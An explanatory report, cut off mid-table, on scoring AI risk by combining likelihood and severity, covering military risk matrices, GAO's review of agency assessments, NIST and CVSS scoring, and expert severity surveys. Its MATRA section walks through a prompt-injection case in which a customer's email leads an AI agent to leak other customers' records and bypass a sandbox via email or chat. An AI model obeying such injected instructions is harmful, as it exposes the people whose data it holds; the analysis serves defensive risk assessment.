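# Scoring the probability and severity of AI risk together: vulnerability, adversary capability, autonomy and human intervention as risk factors

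## What a risk matrix is and why AI adds factors to it

A risk matrix is a grid that assigns a risk level to each pairing of a likelihood rating and a severity rating. Safety engineers use it to decide which hazards to deal with first and who must sign off on those that remain. The method is decades old in defence and aerospace, and governments, companies and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). Many also score factors that the ordinary grid leaves out, such as an attacker's skill or whether a person could stop the system in time. The result is a composite score, a single rating or number built from several separately scored risk factors. There is no single standard for which factors to include or how to combine them.

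The grid is based on a definition of risk that combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) takes this definition from the European Union's AI Act. A probability is a number between 0 and 1, whereas a likelihood rating is a graded judgement such as "remote" or "frequent". Severity is how much harm follows if the event happens. A navigation app that misspells street names every day poses little risk because the harm is trivial, while a fault in a dam's control software may deserve a great deal of attention even if engineers expect it to be very rare.

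### From a pair of ratings to a risk level

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), contains the risk matrix that American defence programmes use unless they get formal approval for a variant. The matrix has four severity categories. Catastrophic harm includes a death or a loss of $10 million or more. Critical harm includes permanent partial disability or a loss of at least $1 million. Marginal harm includes an injury that makes someone miss a day of work or a loss of at least $100,000. Anything smaller is Negligible. The probability levels run from A (Frequent) to E (Improbable), with F for hazards that designers have removed.

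| Likelihood rating | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Marginal | 4 Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

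Suppose an uncrewed delivery vehicle on an army base steers by camera and could hit a pedestrian. A collision at road speed could kill, so the severity is 1. Engineers think a collision is likely to happen at some time in the vehicle's life, which matches the definition of probability level C. The code is therefore 1C, and the risk level is High. A representative of the people who will use the system must formally concur before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk.

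GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists the version amended by Change 1 in September 2023 as the current standard. That version may not remain current, because two Pentagon officials, DeLuca and Vega (2024), reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard. The group could revise the standard, cancel it, or adopt standards from outside government.

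All of these ratings use ordinal scales, whose levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. Frequent is more likely than Probable, but the letters don't show how much more likely. The direction of the numbers is also a convention, so the worst severity is 1 in the military grid and 5 in the five-point matrix that Gipiškis and colleagues describe for general-purpose AI.

The lowest likelihood rating can mean very different things in different risk matrices. In the military standard, Improbable generally means less than one in a million. In an example from Gipiškis and colleagues, the lowest rating means less than 1%. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) compares the military scale with NASA's and reports that NASA's lowest rating covers everything up to 20%. A one-in-six chance and a one-in-a-million chance would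 therefore get the same NASA rating, although the first is more than 160,000 times as probable. Copying a "low" likelihood from one organisation's matrix into another's can change its meaning, and doing arithmetic on such labels introduces further errors.

The risk levels are also ordinal, and they are coarse. Leaving out eliminated hazards, the matrix sorts twenty pairings of severity and probability into four levels. Eight of the pairings are rated Medium, including both a trivial fault that happens all the time (4A) and a lethal one that engineers expect never to see (1E).

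### Risk before and after safeguards

A rating also depends on which safeguards the assessor considers. The Department of Defense uses the term initial risk for the first assessment of a hazard, which is kept as a fixed baseline. Target risk is the level the programme manager plans to reach by adding safeguards. Event risk applies to one configuration of the system during an event such as a flight test or its first use in the field.

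Safeguards can reduce either the severity or the probability of harm. If engineers cap the delivery vehicle at walking pace, a collision might make the victim miss a few days of work at most. The severity falls to Marginal, the code becomes 3C and the risk is Medium. If they instead add an independent radar that applies the brakes, a collision could still kill, but its probability falls to Remote. The code becomes 1D and the risk is Serious. The same vehicle can therefore be rated High, Serious or Medium depending on which safeguards the assessor assumes, and readers who don't know that assumption can learn little from a single rating.

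The standard also ranks safeguards by how well they tend to work. Removing the hazard comes first, followed by design changes, engineered devices such as the radar, and warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and no amount of training can move a hazard to level F.

The lower controls on this list depend on someone being there to heed the warning or follow the procedure. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote model safety arguments for the British defence laboratory Dstl, recommend comparing the risk before and after safeguards. They expect safeguards to reduce the risk less for autonomous systems, because with no operator on board there are fewer operational controls to add. Remote monitoring can partly compensate, but it needs trained staff and may not be effective in every situation.

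### Why two ratings fall short for AI

In principle, a risk matrix needs only the probability and severity of each harm. The true values would already account for factors such as an attacker's skill or a system's speed. But nobody knows those values for AI, and the usual ways of estimating likelihood work badly.

The military grid is a tool for accidents rather than attacks. The Department of Defense defines a mishap as an event that results in unintentional harm. Past accident rates are a fair guide to future accidents as long as conditions stay roughly the same, but an attacker looks for the conditions under which the system fails and chooses when to strike. Gipiškis and colleagues collect several examples. Models that accept images or sound as well as text are typically not equally robust in each, so attackers can target the weakest. A harmful request is more likely to get past a model's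 safeguards if it is in a language that was scarce in the model's safety training. A model that fails on one random input in ten thousand may fail nearly every time for an attacker who has found that input.

Software also lacks the failure statistics that engineers have for hardware. Engineers can estimate how often a bearing will fail because they have watched thousands wear out. Software fails when it meets a situation that its design handles badly, and every copy of the program shares the flaw. In the same standard that contains the grid, the Department of Defense acknowledges that the probability of a single software function failing is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be derived from historical data. For software, the standard therefore pairs severity with how much control the software has over the hardware (its software control categories).

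Machine learning, in which a system learns its behaviour from data, makes the estimate harder still. Developers usually measure accuracy on test data, which doesn't give an accident rate. For example, Bloomfield and colleagues considered it plausible to claim that a tracking system using 2021 technology identifies 80% of the pedestrians who are visible for at least one second. To turn that figure into a likelihood rating, an assessor would have to know how often a missed pedestrian is in the vehicle's path and how often another sensor catches the mistake. The fallback Bloomfield and colleagues give is to assume the worst case, or to start with a limited deployment and gather experience. Assuming the worst is prudent for one system, but doing it for every system pushes them all towards the top of the grid, so the matrix no longer ranks them.

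A system acting alone may also finish before anyone can stop it. Hobbs and Li distinguish teams in which a person approves every action, teams in which a person supervises while the system acts, and teams in which the system acts with no human involvement except perhaps some initial guidance. Approval suits slow decisions, such as planning a route. When decisions come faster than people can think, a nominal supervisor may have no influence on the outcome. The same fault can end in a near miss or a disaster, depending on how much time people have to intervene.

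Autonomy does not always add risk, though. Hobbs and Li describe a system on the F-16 fighter that takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It acts only after a human pilot would have reacted, and it has saved 13 pilots' lives. The system contains no machine learning, but it poses a problem for any scoring scheme that adds points simply because a system acts without permission.

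Composite matrices deal with these difficulties by scoring the underlying causes. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system or its surroundings that can lead to harm through an attack or an accident. For example, an AI assistant is vulnerable if it obeys instructions hidden in a web page. Adversary capability is the skill, tools, access and resources an attacker has. A vulnerability is less pressing if only a well-funded state could exploit it.

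Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without a person approving each action. Gipiškis and colleagues warn against confusing it with agency, the pursuit of an objective by acting on the environment. For example, an assistant that carries out a long plan but asks before every step has agency but little autonomy. The intervention window is the time between the first detectable sign of a harmful action and the point after which nobody can prevent the harm. Predictability is how well people can foresee the system's behaviour in use from what they know about it. When predictability is low, all the other scores are less reliable.

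### What US agencies delivered

Government agencies have had trouble producing even the two basic ratings. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave nine federal agencies 90 days to assess the risks of AI in the critical infrastructure they oversee, such as water, energy and health care, and to propose ways to reduce them. It also required them to repeat the exercise every year. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), coordinated the work. The agencies submitted 17 assessments, one for each of 16 sectors and one for election systems.

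The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), GAO staff checked all 17 assessments against six activities drawn from federal guidance. They counted an activity as fully addressed only if the assessment covered every element of it.

| Activity | Assessments that fully addressed it (of 17) | What the others lacked |
|---|---|---|
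| Document the method | 15 | Two omitted elements such as their sources |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | Nothing |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | Sixteen did so in part, one not at all; only one gave a likelihood |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | None measured both magnitude and probability of harm |
| Identify safeguards | 16 | One named none |
| Match safeguards to risks | 0 | Seven did so in part, ten not at all |

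Most of the assessments described threats, vulnerabilities and the level of impact. The agencies therefore had several inputs for a composite score but lacked the rating they needed to rank one use of AI against another. GAO found that agencies had failed to match safeguards to risks partly because they had not yet worked out how large the risks were. The review checked whether the documents were complete, not whether their judgements were right.

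In the review, GAO treats threat, vulnerability, likelihood and impact as four factors, but defines likelihood as the probability that a given threat is capable of exploiting a given vulnerability. An assessor who scores all four separately and adds them up counts the same weakness twice, because the likelihood score already reflects vulnerability.

The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline, how quickly uses of AI were changing, and a lack of data. The template that DHS supplied in 2023 was also at fault, because it did not ask for likelihood or a level of risk. Adding those questions is easy, but getting the data to answer them is harder. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, quoted David Hinchman, the GAO director in charge of the review, as saying that agencies were "just starting to keep those records".

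Progress since then has been slow. In August 2024 CISA issued a better template and invited percentages or rankings, but the template still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. A DHS framework from November 2024 covered impact but not likelihood. DHS accepted GAO's recommendation to close the gaps and promised new guidance by 31 March 2025, two months after the second round of assessments was due. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before that round was due.

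As of February 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation as open. DHS said the work was on hold because of a wider review of federal infrastructure policy, which began with another executive order in March 2025. The department moved the expected completion date to 31 March 2027. CISA's role has become less certain. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported in November 2026 that the new White House group on AI did not include CISA, and that experts thought the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators on AI security without it.

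## Estimating probability from vulnerabilities and adversary capability

The agencies that GAO reviewed had described threats and vulnerabilities but had not used them to rate likelihood. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the US federal government's guidance on computer security, had offered a procedure for doing so for more than a decade in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30). NIST published this edition in September 2012 to replace one from 2002. It predates today's AI assistants, but at least one recent method for AI agents builds on it.

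### The NIST likelihood method

NIST divides likelihood into the chance that someone starts an attack and the chance that the attack, once started, does harm. Assessors rate each on a five-level ordinal scale from Very Low to Very High and then combine the two ratings. They also specify a period, such as the next six months, because an attack that is unlikely this month may be almost certain within ten years.

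The work begins with the attacker. Assessors rate capability, intent and targeting separately. The table paraphrases three of the five levels.

| Level | Capability | Intent | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | Very sophisticated and well resourced; can keep up coordinated attacks | Wants to cripple or destroy a core function | Studies one organisation persistently, including its key staff and suppliers |
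| Moderate | Moderate skill and resources; can manage several successful attacks | Wants particular sensitive information, or a foothold from which to disrupt | Uses public information to pursue particular high-value organisations |
| Very Low | Very limited skill and resources | Wants to disrupt or deface, and doesn't mind being noticed | May have no particular target |

Assessors choose a level for the chance that an attack starts and write down their reasons, as there is no formula for calculating it from these three ratings. NIST gives three grounds for expecting no attack: the attack needs more capability than the attacker has (and the attacker knows it), the attacker doesn't expect to gain anything, or the attacker isn't pursuing this organisation. Any one of these is enough, so averaging the three ratings would be a mistake. For example, a highly skilled group with no interest in a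 hospital is unlikely to attack it, even if the average is high.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to answer patients' emails and look up their appointments, and the assessors are worried about criminals who sell medical records. They rate the criminals' capability and intent Moderate, but their targeting Low, because the criminals look for hospitals in general and not for this one. The assessors therefore rate the likelihood that an attack starts as Moderate, which NIST describes as "somewhat likely".

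Next, the assessors rate the chance that an attack does harm. This depends on the system's vulnerabilities, the safeguards in place, and what NIST calls predisposing conditions, such as whether the system has a network connection. They choose High because the hospital's assistant sometimes follows instructions hidden in an email and can open every patient's record.

The last step is to look up the overall likelihood in the table below. Its rows show the chance that an attack starts, and its columns show the chance that it does harm.

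| Attack starts | Harm: Very High | Harm: High | Harm: Moderate | Harm: Low | Harm: Very Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | Very High | Very High | High | Moderate | Low |
| High | Very High | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Low | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low | Very Low |
| Very Low | Low | Low | Low | Very Low | Very Low |

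The hospital's overall likelihood is Moderate. If its engineers limit the assistant to the records of the patient who wrote the email, the chance of harm might fall to Low, which would make the overall likelihood Low too.

Probabilities do not combine this way, because harm requires an attack to start and then to succeed, and the probability of both can't exceed the probability of either. Yet in 14 of the 25 cells, the overall rating is higher than the lower of the two inputs. For example, a Low chance of an attack and a Very High chance of harm give Moderate. On NIST's scale from 0 to 100, Low ends at 20 and Moderate starts at 21. If those numbers were percentages, a 20% chance of an attack that is certain to do harm would be a 20% chance of harm, which is still Low. NIST acknowledges in a footnote that the result is only "a likelihood score". Erring on the high side may be sensible in security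 work, but multiplying such a score by a sum of money does not give an expected loss.

Instead of using this table, NIST lets organisations take the higher of the two ratings, the lower, either one alone, or a weighted average, as long as they state the rule. Two organisations that both rate the chance of attack Low and the chance of harm Very High could therefore report different overall likelihoods, anywhere from Low to Very High, depending on the rules they chose.

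The method also makes it easy to count the same thing twice. An adversary's capability affects both the chance that an attack starts and the chance that it does harm. This is reasonable, since skilled attackers both try more and succeed more, but one wrong capability rating then distorts both estimates. The vulnerability scale is a bigger problem because it combines how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness with how bad the result would be. An assessor who uses that rating to estimate likelihood, and then combines the likelihood with a severity rating, counts severity twice.

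Ratings for attacks are harder to check than ratings for accidents. NIST ties its accident scale to frequencies. Moderate, for example, means one to ten times a year, which an organisation can compare with its own records. The attack scale uses only phrases such as "highly likely".

### What a CVSS score measures

Assessors can usually find a published score for ordinary software flaws. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates these flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports computer security response teams, owns the system. Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) specifies version 4.0.

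The base score combines two sets of metrics. Five cover how an attacker exploits the flaw: whether the attack works over the internet or needs physical access, whether the attacker must get past built-in protections, whether the attack depends on conditions such as timing, what account privileges it requires, and whether another person has to do something, such as open a file. The other six record the loss of confidentiality, integrity (whether data can be trusted) and availability, both in the flawed system and in other systems the attack affects.

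None of these metrics measures how likely an attack is. Scorers assume a reasonable worst case for the consequences and an attacker who already knows the flaw perfectly and has advanced knowledge of the target. Adversary capability is therefore fixed at a high level and doesn't affect the score. A flaw that nobody has ever exploited can have the same base score as one that criminals exploit every day. For this reason, FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes the base score as a measure of severity and warns against using it alone to assess risk. The National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US government's public catalogue of software flaws, states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk".

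FIRST uses "severity" more broadly than a risk matrix does, to cover how easy an attack is as well as how much harm follows. One metric, which comes close to measuring likelihood, gives higher scores to flaws that attackers can reach over the internet, partly because more people could exploit them.

A separate metric, Exploit Maturity, records whether someone has reported attacks or made tools that simplify them, whether only demonstration code is public, or whether neither is known. If nobody fills it in, the calculation uses the worst of these values. The National Vulnerability Database supplies only base metrics, and it gives a flaw the maximum score of 10.0 if the vendor has published no details, so a 10.0 doesn't always mean that the flaw is extremely dangerous.

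FIRST leaves each organisation to add Exploit Maturity and adjust the score to its own circumstances. The owner of a flawed machine on an isolated network can lower its score by changing the listed attack route from the internet to the local network. FIRST asks publishers to label each score with the groups of metrics used. CVSS-B uses only base metrics, while CVSS-BTE also uses threat and environmental metrics. The label partly avoids a problem with military ratings, where readers can't tell which safeguards the assessor assumed.

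In the NIST method, CVSS exploitability metrics can inform the likelihood that an attack does harm, and CVSS impact metrics can inform severity. Using the whole CVSS score as a likelihood would count impact twice, because the score already includes it. Separate exploit prediction scores estimate how likely attackers are to use a flaw. An extension of CVSS for AI agents adds factors such as autonomy.

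### MATRA and attacks on AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to run commands or send messages. A flaw in an agent is hard to score in isolation because the harm from tricking the model depends on which tools and data it can reach. The same flaw may be trivial in a chat window and serious in a system connected to a customer database. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, May 2026) adapts the NIST method to AI agents.

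Van hamme and colleagues are mainly concerned with prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into material that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. They say current defences can make this less likely but can't rule it out. MATRA therefore gives a lot of weight to what an agent could do once tricked.

Assessors first map how data moves through the system and ask the system's owner how bad it would be to lose each asset. For each serious outcome, they draw an attack tree, a diagram that divides the outcome into the objectives an attacker must achieve and the possible routes to each. They leave out attackers who have no motive or no access, so capability is the only one of NIST's three attacker ratings they still need to score for each route.

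To score a route, assessors compare the attacker's capability with the skill the route requires. MATRA calls the result capability fit.

| Attacker capability | Low skill needed | Moderate skill needed | High skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High fit | High fit | High fit |
| Moderate | High fit | High fit | Moderate fit |
| Low | High fit | Moderate fit | Low fit |

They then rate the chance that the route succeeds despite the existing safeguards. A second table combines this chance with capability fit to give the likelihood of the route.

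| Capability fit | Low remaining chance | Moderate remaining chance | High remaining chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Moderate | High | High |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |

An attacker will probably take the easiest route to an objective, so the objective gets the rating of its most likely route. The attacker must achieve every objective to cause the outcome, so the outcome gets the rating of its least likely objective.

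Van hamme and colleagues tried the method on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. They imagined a solo developer who uses the agent to help run an online booking platform. The agent can run commands, query the platform's live database, answer customers' emails and chat with the developer. In one scenario, a malicious customer with Low capability emails the support address to obtain other customers' records. The customer's two objectives are to make the agent follow their instructions and to get the data out.

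An attacker can make the agent obey with little more than a persuasive message containing instructions, which suggests that the skill required is Low and the fit is High. The agent is supposed to read customers' emails, so no safeguard keeps the message out, and the remaining chance of success is High. The second table then gives a High likelihood, and would do so even if the fit were Moderate.

Van hamme and colleagues rated the likelihood of getting the data out as High without effective safeguards and Low with them. Only the Moderate row of the second table contains both results, so this objective must have a Moderate fit. For a customer of Low capability, a Moderate fit means the step requires Moderate skill. Nothing blocks the step in OpenClaw's default configuration, so its likelihood is High. The likelihood of both objectives, and of the whole outcome, is then High. The impact is also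 High, which puts the risk at 9, the top of MATRA's scale.

In the case study, running the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment without network access, blocked one route for leaking data. The risk stayed at 9 because the agent could still send data by email or in its chat replies. It fell to 3 only with two more safeguards, a list of permitted email recipients and a filter on the agent's replies. The chance of tricking the agent stayed High throughout, so all of the improvement came from limiting what a tricked agent could do.

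MATRA also covers accidents. In another scenario, the developer asks the agent to cancel old unpaid bookings, and the agent cancels the paid ones too. With no attacker, assessors replace capability fit with the chance that the agent makes such a mistake, which Van hamme and colleagues rate as Moderate. The accident's overall likelihood cannot exceed that chance, so it stays at Moderate, although the attack table would have given High because nothing stops the agent from changing the database. The resulting risk is 6, and a read-only database account reduces it to 3.

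The risk score of 6 may be too high. Van hamme and colleagues rated the impact of accidental damage to the database as Moderate and of deliberate damage as High. They then gave each scenario the worst impact across all its possible causes, so they scored the accidental damage as High. With a Moderate impact, its risk score would be 4.

All of these ratings are expert judgements, not measured success rates. Basing the estimate on only the most likely route can also understate the danger when several routes are moderately likely to work. If an attacker can try three independent routes that each work 30% of the time, the chance that at least one works is about 66%. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend considering all the routes as well as the easiest one.

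### Attackers who respond to the defences

The sandbox failed to reduce the score because the attacker could switch to another way out. NIST calls this kind of response threat shifting. An attacker who meets a safeguard may wait, pick a less protected target, bring more resources or change methods. MATRA accounts for some of this by scoring the easiest route within a system, but many scoring formulas account for none of it.

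The best-known example comes from counter-terrorism, where the US Department of Homeland Security and others have set priorities for protecting infrastructure with the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008) that the formula can fail to direct resources to where they would reduce risk most.

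Multiplying the factors' averages is unreliable because the factors depend on each other. Suppose attackers strike site A on a random half of all days, and its defences are down on an independent random half. Multiplying the averages gives 25%, and attacks do succeed on about 25% of days. At site B, attackers strike on 40% of days and the defences are down on 40%, so the same formula gives 16%. But if B's attackers watch the site and strike exactly when the defences are down, they succeed on 40% of days. The formula ranks A above B even though B is more dangerous.

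The multiplication is correct if vulnerability means the chance of success on the days attackers choose to strike. At site B that chance is 100%, but an assessor who inspects the defences without knowing how attackers choose those days will estimate it at 40%.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, described cases in which the assessment changes what attackers do. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker might avoid the top two, which the defender has probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which look unlikely to work, and choose the one in the middle. The attacks the experts thought most likely would then never happen. A different attacker might trust the experts' judgement of which attack would work best and choose that one, so a random ranking would have predicted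 the attack just as well.

Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or prepare partly for both, cutting each toll to 200,000. B seems the obvious choice for the attacker, so a defender following a conventional analysis would prepare for B alone.

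Suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and the attacker then uses it. Otherwise the attacker uses A, which still has a 30% chance of success. Preparing only for B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while preparing for both saves 576,000. If the attacker can't learn much in advance, preparing for B alone is better. The right defence therefore depends on what the attacker can find out, which the formula leaves out.

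Brown and Cox quote several replies from defenders of the formula. Ezell and colleagues argued in 2010 that expected loss is "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk. They said that every probability depends on what the assessor currently knows, whether it concerns terrorism, earthquakes or machinery. In a later letter, Ezell and Collins added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work on real problems.

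Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't account for information the attacker has and they lack. They also pointed out that one counterexample, however small, is enough to disprove a general claim. This is logically correct, but it doesn't show how often the formula fails in practice. Their stronger point is that nobody had shown that the formula performs better than chance.

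Threat, vulnerability and consequence remain useful for breaking risk down even if they aren't multiplied. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) called the three factors a "philosophically suitable framework" for this. It wrote risk as a function of them, which leaves open how to combine them.

Cox's alternative comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence with the least bad outcome. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes the 2008 paper as calling such two-level models a useful alternative to multiplying scores. In the OpenClaw case, a developer using this approach would see, before building the sandbox, that the attacker would get around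 it by emailing the data.

The defender still has to know what the attacker wants and can do. When that is uncertain, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, in which the defender lists the plausible possibilities and chooses the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. In their two-plan example, the attacker might be able to research neither plan, only B, or both. Across those three possibilities, the worst expected loss is 342,000 lives if the defender prepares only for B and 144,000 if the defender prepares for both. Preparing for both is therefore safer when the defender doesn't know which possibility is true, although preparing for B alone would do better against an attacker who can't research either plan.

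### Capability ratings that go out of date

A capability rating reflects the tools available to an attacker on the day of the assessment. FIRST notes that easy-to-use attack code, once public, adds unskilled people to the pool of potential attackers. An AI model that writes such code on request can have the same effect. AI can also help attackers from inside the system they are attacking. In the OpenClaw case from 2026, the malicious customer doesn't need to know how to query a database, because the agent does it for them. In an ordinary booking system, the same customer would have had to find and exploit a technical flaw. Van hamme and colleagues gave this attacker the lowest capability rating on their scale but the highest possible risk score. The case study doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed, but it shows that low skill is no longer a good reason to expect low risk.

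Suppose the developer adds all the safeguards, gets a risk of 3 and leaves the assessment unchanged for a year. During that year, AI tools give the same customers Moderate capability. The table shows the score the assessors would get if they repeated the assessment.

| Customer's capability | Remaining chance of getting data out | Likelihood of the outcome | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (original assessment) | Low | Low | 3 |
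| Moderate | Low | Moderate | 6 |
| Moderate | Moderate | High | 9 |

Changing the capability rating alone doubles the score. If the better-equipped customers also find ways around the safeguards and the remaining chance of success rises to Moderate, the risk returns to 9, even though the developer's system hasn't changed. In the default configuration, the risk is 9 whichever capability rating the assessors use, because the score can't go any higher. An outdated capability rating is therefore most harmful where safeguards have lowered the score. The owners of those systems are also the most likely to have accepted the remaining risk.

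NIST lets organisations drop an attack from the assessment if they know of no attacker capable of carrying it out, so some attacks may have no score to update. If a new tool later makes one of these attacks possible, a reviewer who only updates existing ratings will miss it. Reviewers also have to check whether the reasons for earlier exclusions still hold.

NIST warns that any assessment is "bounded in time" and tells organisations to decide how long they can rely on each one. FIRST recommends updating information about attacks as often as possible and automating the updates. An annual review may be too slow for adversary capability even if it is frequent enough for the rest of the assessment. Assessors can reduce the problem by recording which tools they assumed attackers had and recalculating the score with capability one level higher. For the OpenClaw developer, the recalculation would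 have shown from the start that the score of 3 depended on customers remaining unskilled.

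## Grading the severity of harm

An attacker's capability affects how likely harm is, but the severity of the harm depends more on what the system controls and whom it affects. Most severity scales tie each level to something people can count, such as deaths or dollars.

Anchored scales can still rate the same harm very differently. In the military grid, a single death is Catastrophic, the worst of four levels. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-level scale that puts one death in the middle, at Substantial. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has six levels and puts one death in the lowest, "Marginal but non-trivial". An officer deciding whether to field a vehicle mainly needs to know whether it could kill someone, but comparing that vehicle with an AI-designed pandemic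 requires a scale that separates one death from a million.

### Putting unlike harms on one scale

Saeri and colleagues defined their levels for ten areas of harm: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, civil rights, democratic norms and privacy. The table paraphrases four of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
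|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most | Contained breach of basic data at most |
| 2 Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
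| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting more than 1 million people |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy | Global loss of privacy |

Each row treats its entries as equally bad, so listing deaths and dollars side by side implies a price per death. The thresholds for Catastrophic are a million deaths and $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death. Most of the thresholds that Wisakanto and colleagues chose imply $10 million per death, a hundred times as much, though neither group set out to price a life.

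Hurricane Katrina's severity grade depends on the scale used and the type of harm measured. The hurricane killed more than a thousand people and caused roughly $125 billion in damage. On Saeri and colleagues' scale, it would be Severe by deaths but Catastrophic by cost. Wisakanto and colleagues give it as an example of the third of their six levels.

Damage to institutions is harder to place on the scale because it can't be counted. Saeri and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule, which they also class as Catastrophic, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. One expert could choose Catastrophic with a dictatorship in mind and another with a $100 billion fraud in mind, and their ratings would look the same. The ten areas also left out some harms, including harm to AI systems, even though the survey asked about AI welfare. Experts struggled to apply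 the scale to that question, so Saeri and colleagues excluded those ratings from their main charts.

Some assessors avoid comparing unlike harms. The *Appendix* to the AI impact assessment tool from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency describes each level of consequence separately for each category of risk. For access to public services, for example, an Insignificant consequence is a technical fault that causes brief inconvenience. The agency's *Inherent risk assessment* then instructs officials to rate likelihood and consequence for each category. A manager who has to choose between two Severe risks in different categories must still compare unlike harms.

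Another option is to rank harms by severity without putting a number on each. *AI Harmonics* (2025) ranks the groups a system could harm by how severe the harm to each might be, then combines the ranking with how often recorded incidents harmed each group. People may agree more easily on a ranking than on a price, but an ordinal scale doesn't show how much worse one harm is than another.

### One grade or a spread of grades

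The same risk can turn out in many ways, and a single grade records only one of them. Assessors who must pick one have to choose between the most likely outcome and the worst plausible one. Alternatively, they can spread 100 percentage points over all the levels. Here are two invented risks:

| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 1% | 24% | 50% | 24% | 1% |
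| Risk B | 15% | 15% | 40% | 15% | 15% |

Substantial is the most likely level for both A and B, so a matrix that records only the most likely level gives them the same severity grade. Yet B is 15 times as likely to end in catastrophe. If catastrophe means at least a million deaths, that level alone adds at least 150,000 expected deaths for B and 10,000 for A. Averaging the levels, numbered 1 to 5, also gives both risks the same score, exactly 3, because B is also more likely to do almost no harm. Recording the worst plausible level would grade both as Catastrophic.

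A spread also shows which likelihood goes with which severity. The delivery vehicle's code of 1C paired the likelihood of any collision with the severity of a fatal one. If most collisions only injure people, that code overstates the risk.

### What 272 experts expected

Saeri and colleagues collected spreads of this kind in a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries. The researchers invited people from a database of authors and conference attendees, asked them to nominate colleagues, contacted professional networks and let people nominate themselves through a public form. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to work on AI governance and risk. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 completed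 the survey.

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them. The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

For each risk, the experts spread their points twice, once for each of two scenarios covering the five years to late 2030. In the business-as-usual scenario, governments and organisations continue what they already do but add no new safeguards against AI risks. In the pragmatic-mitigations scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or damage on a similar scale in any of the other areas.

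Under business as usual, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
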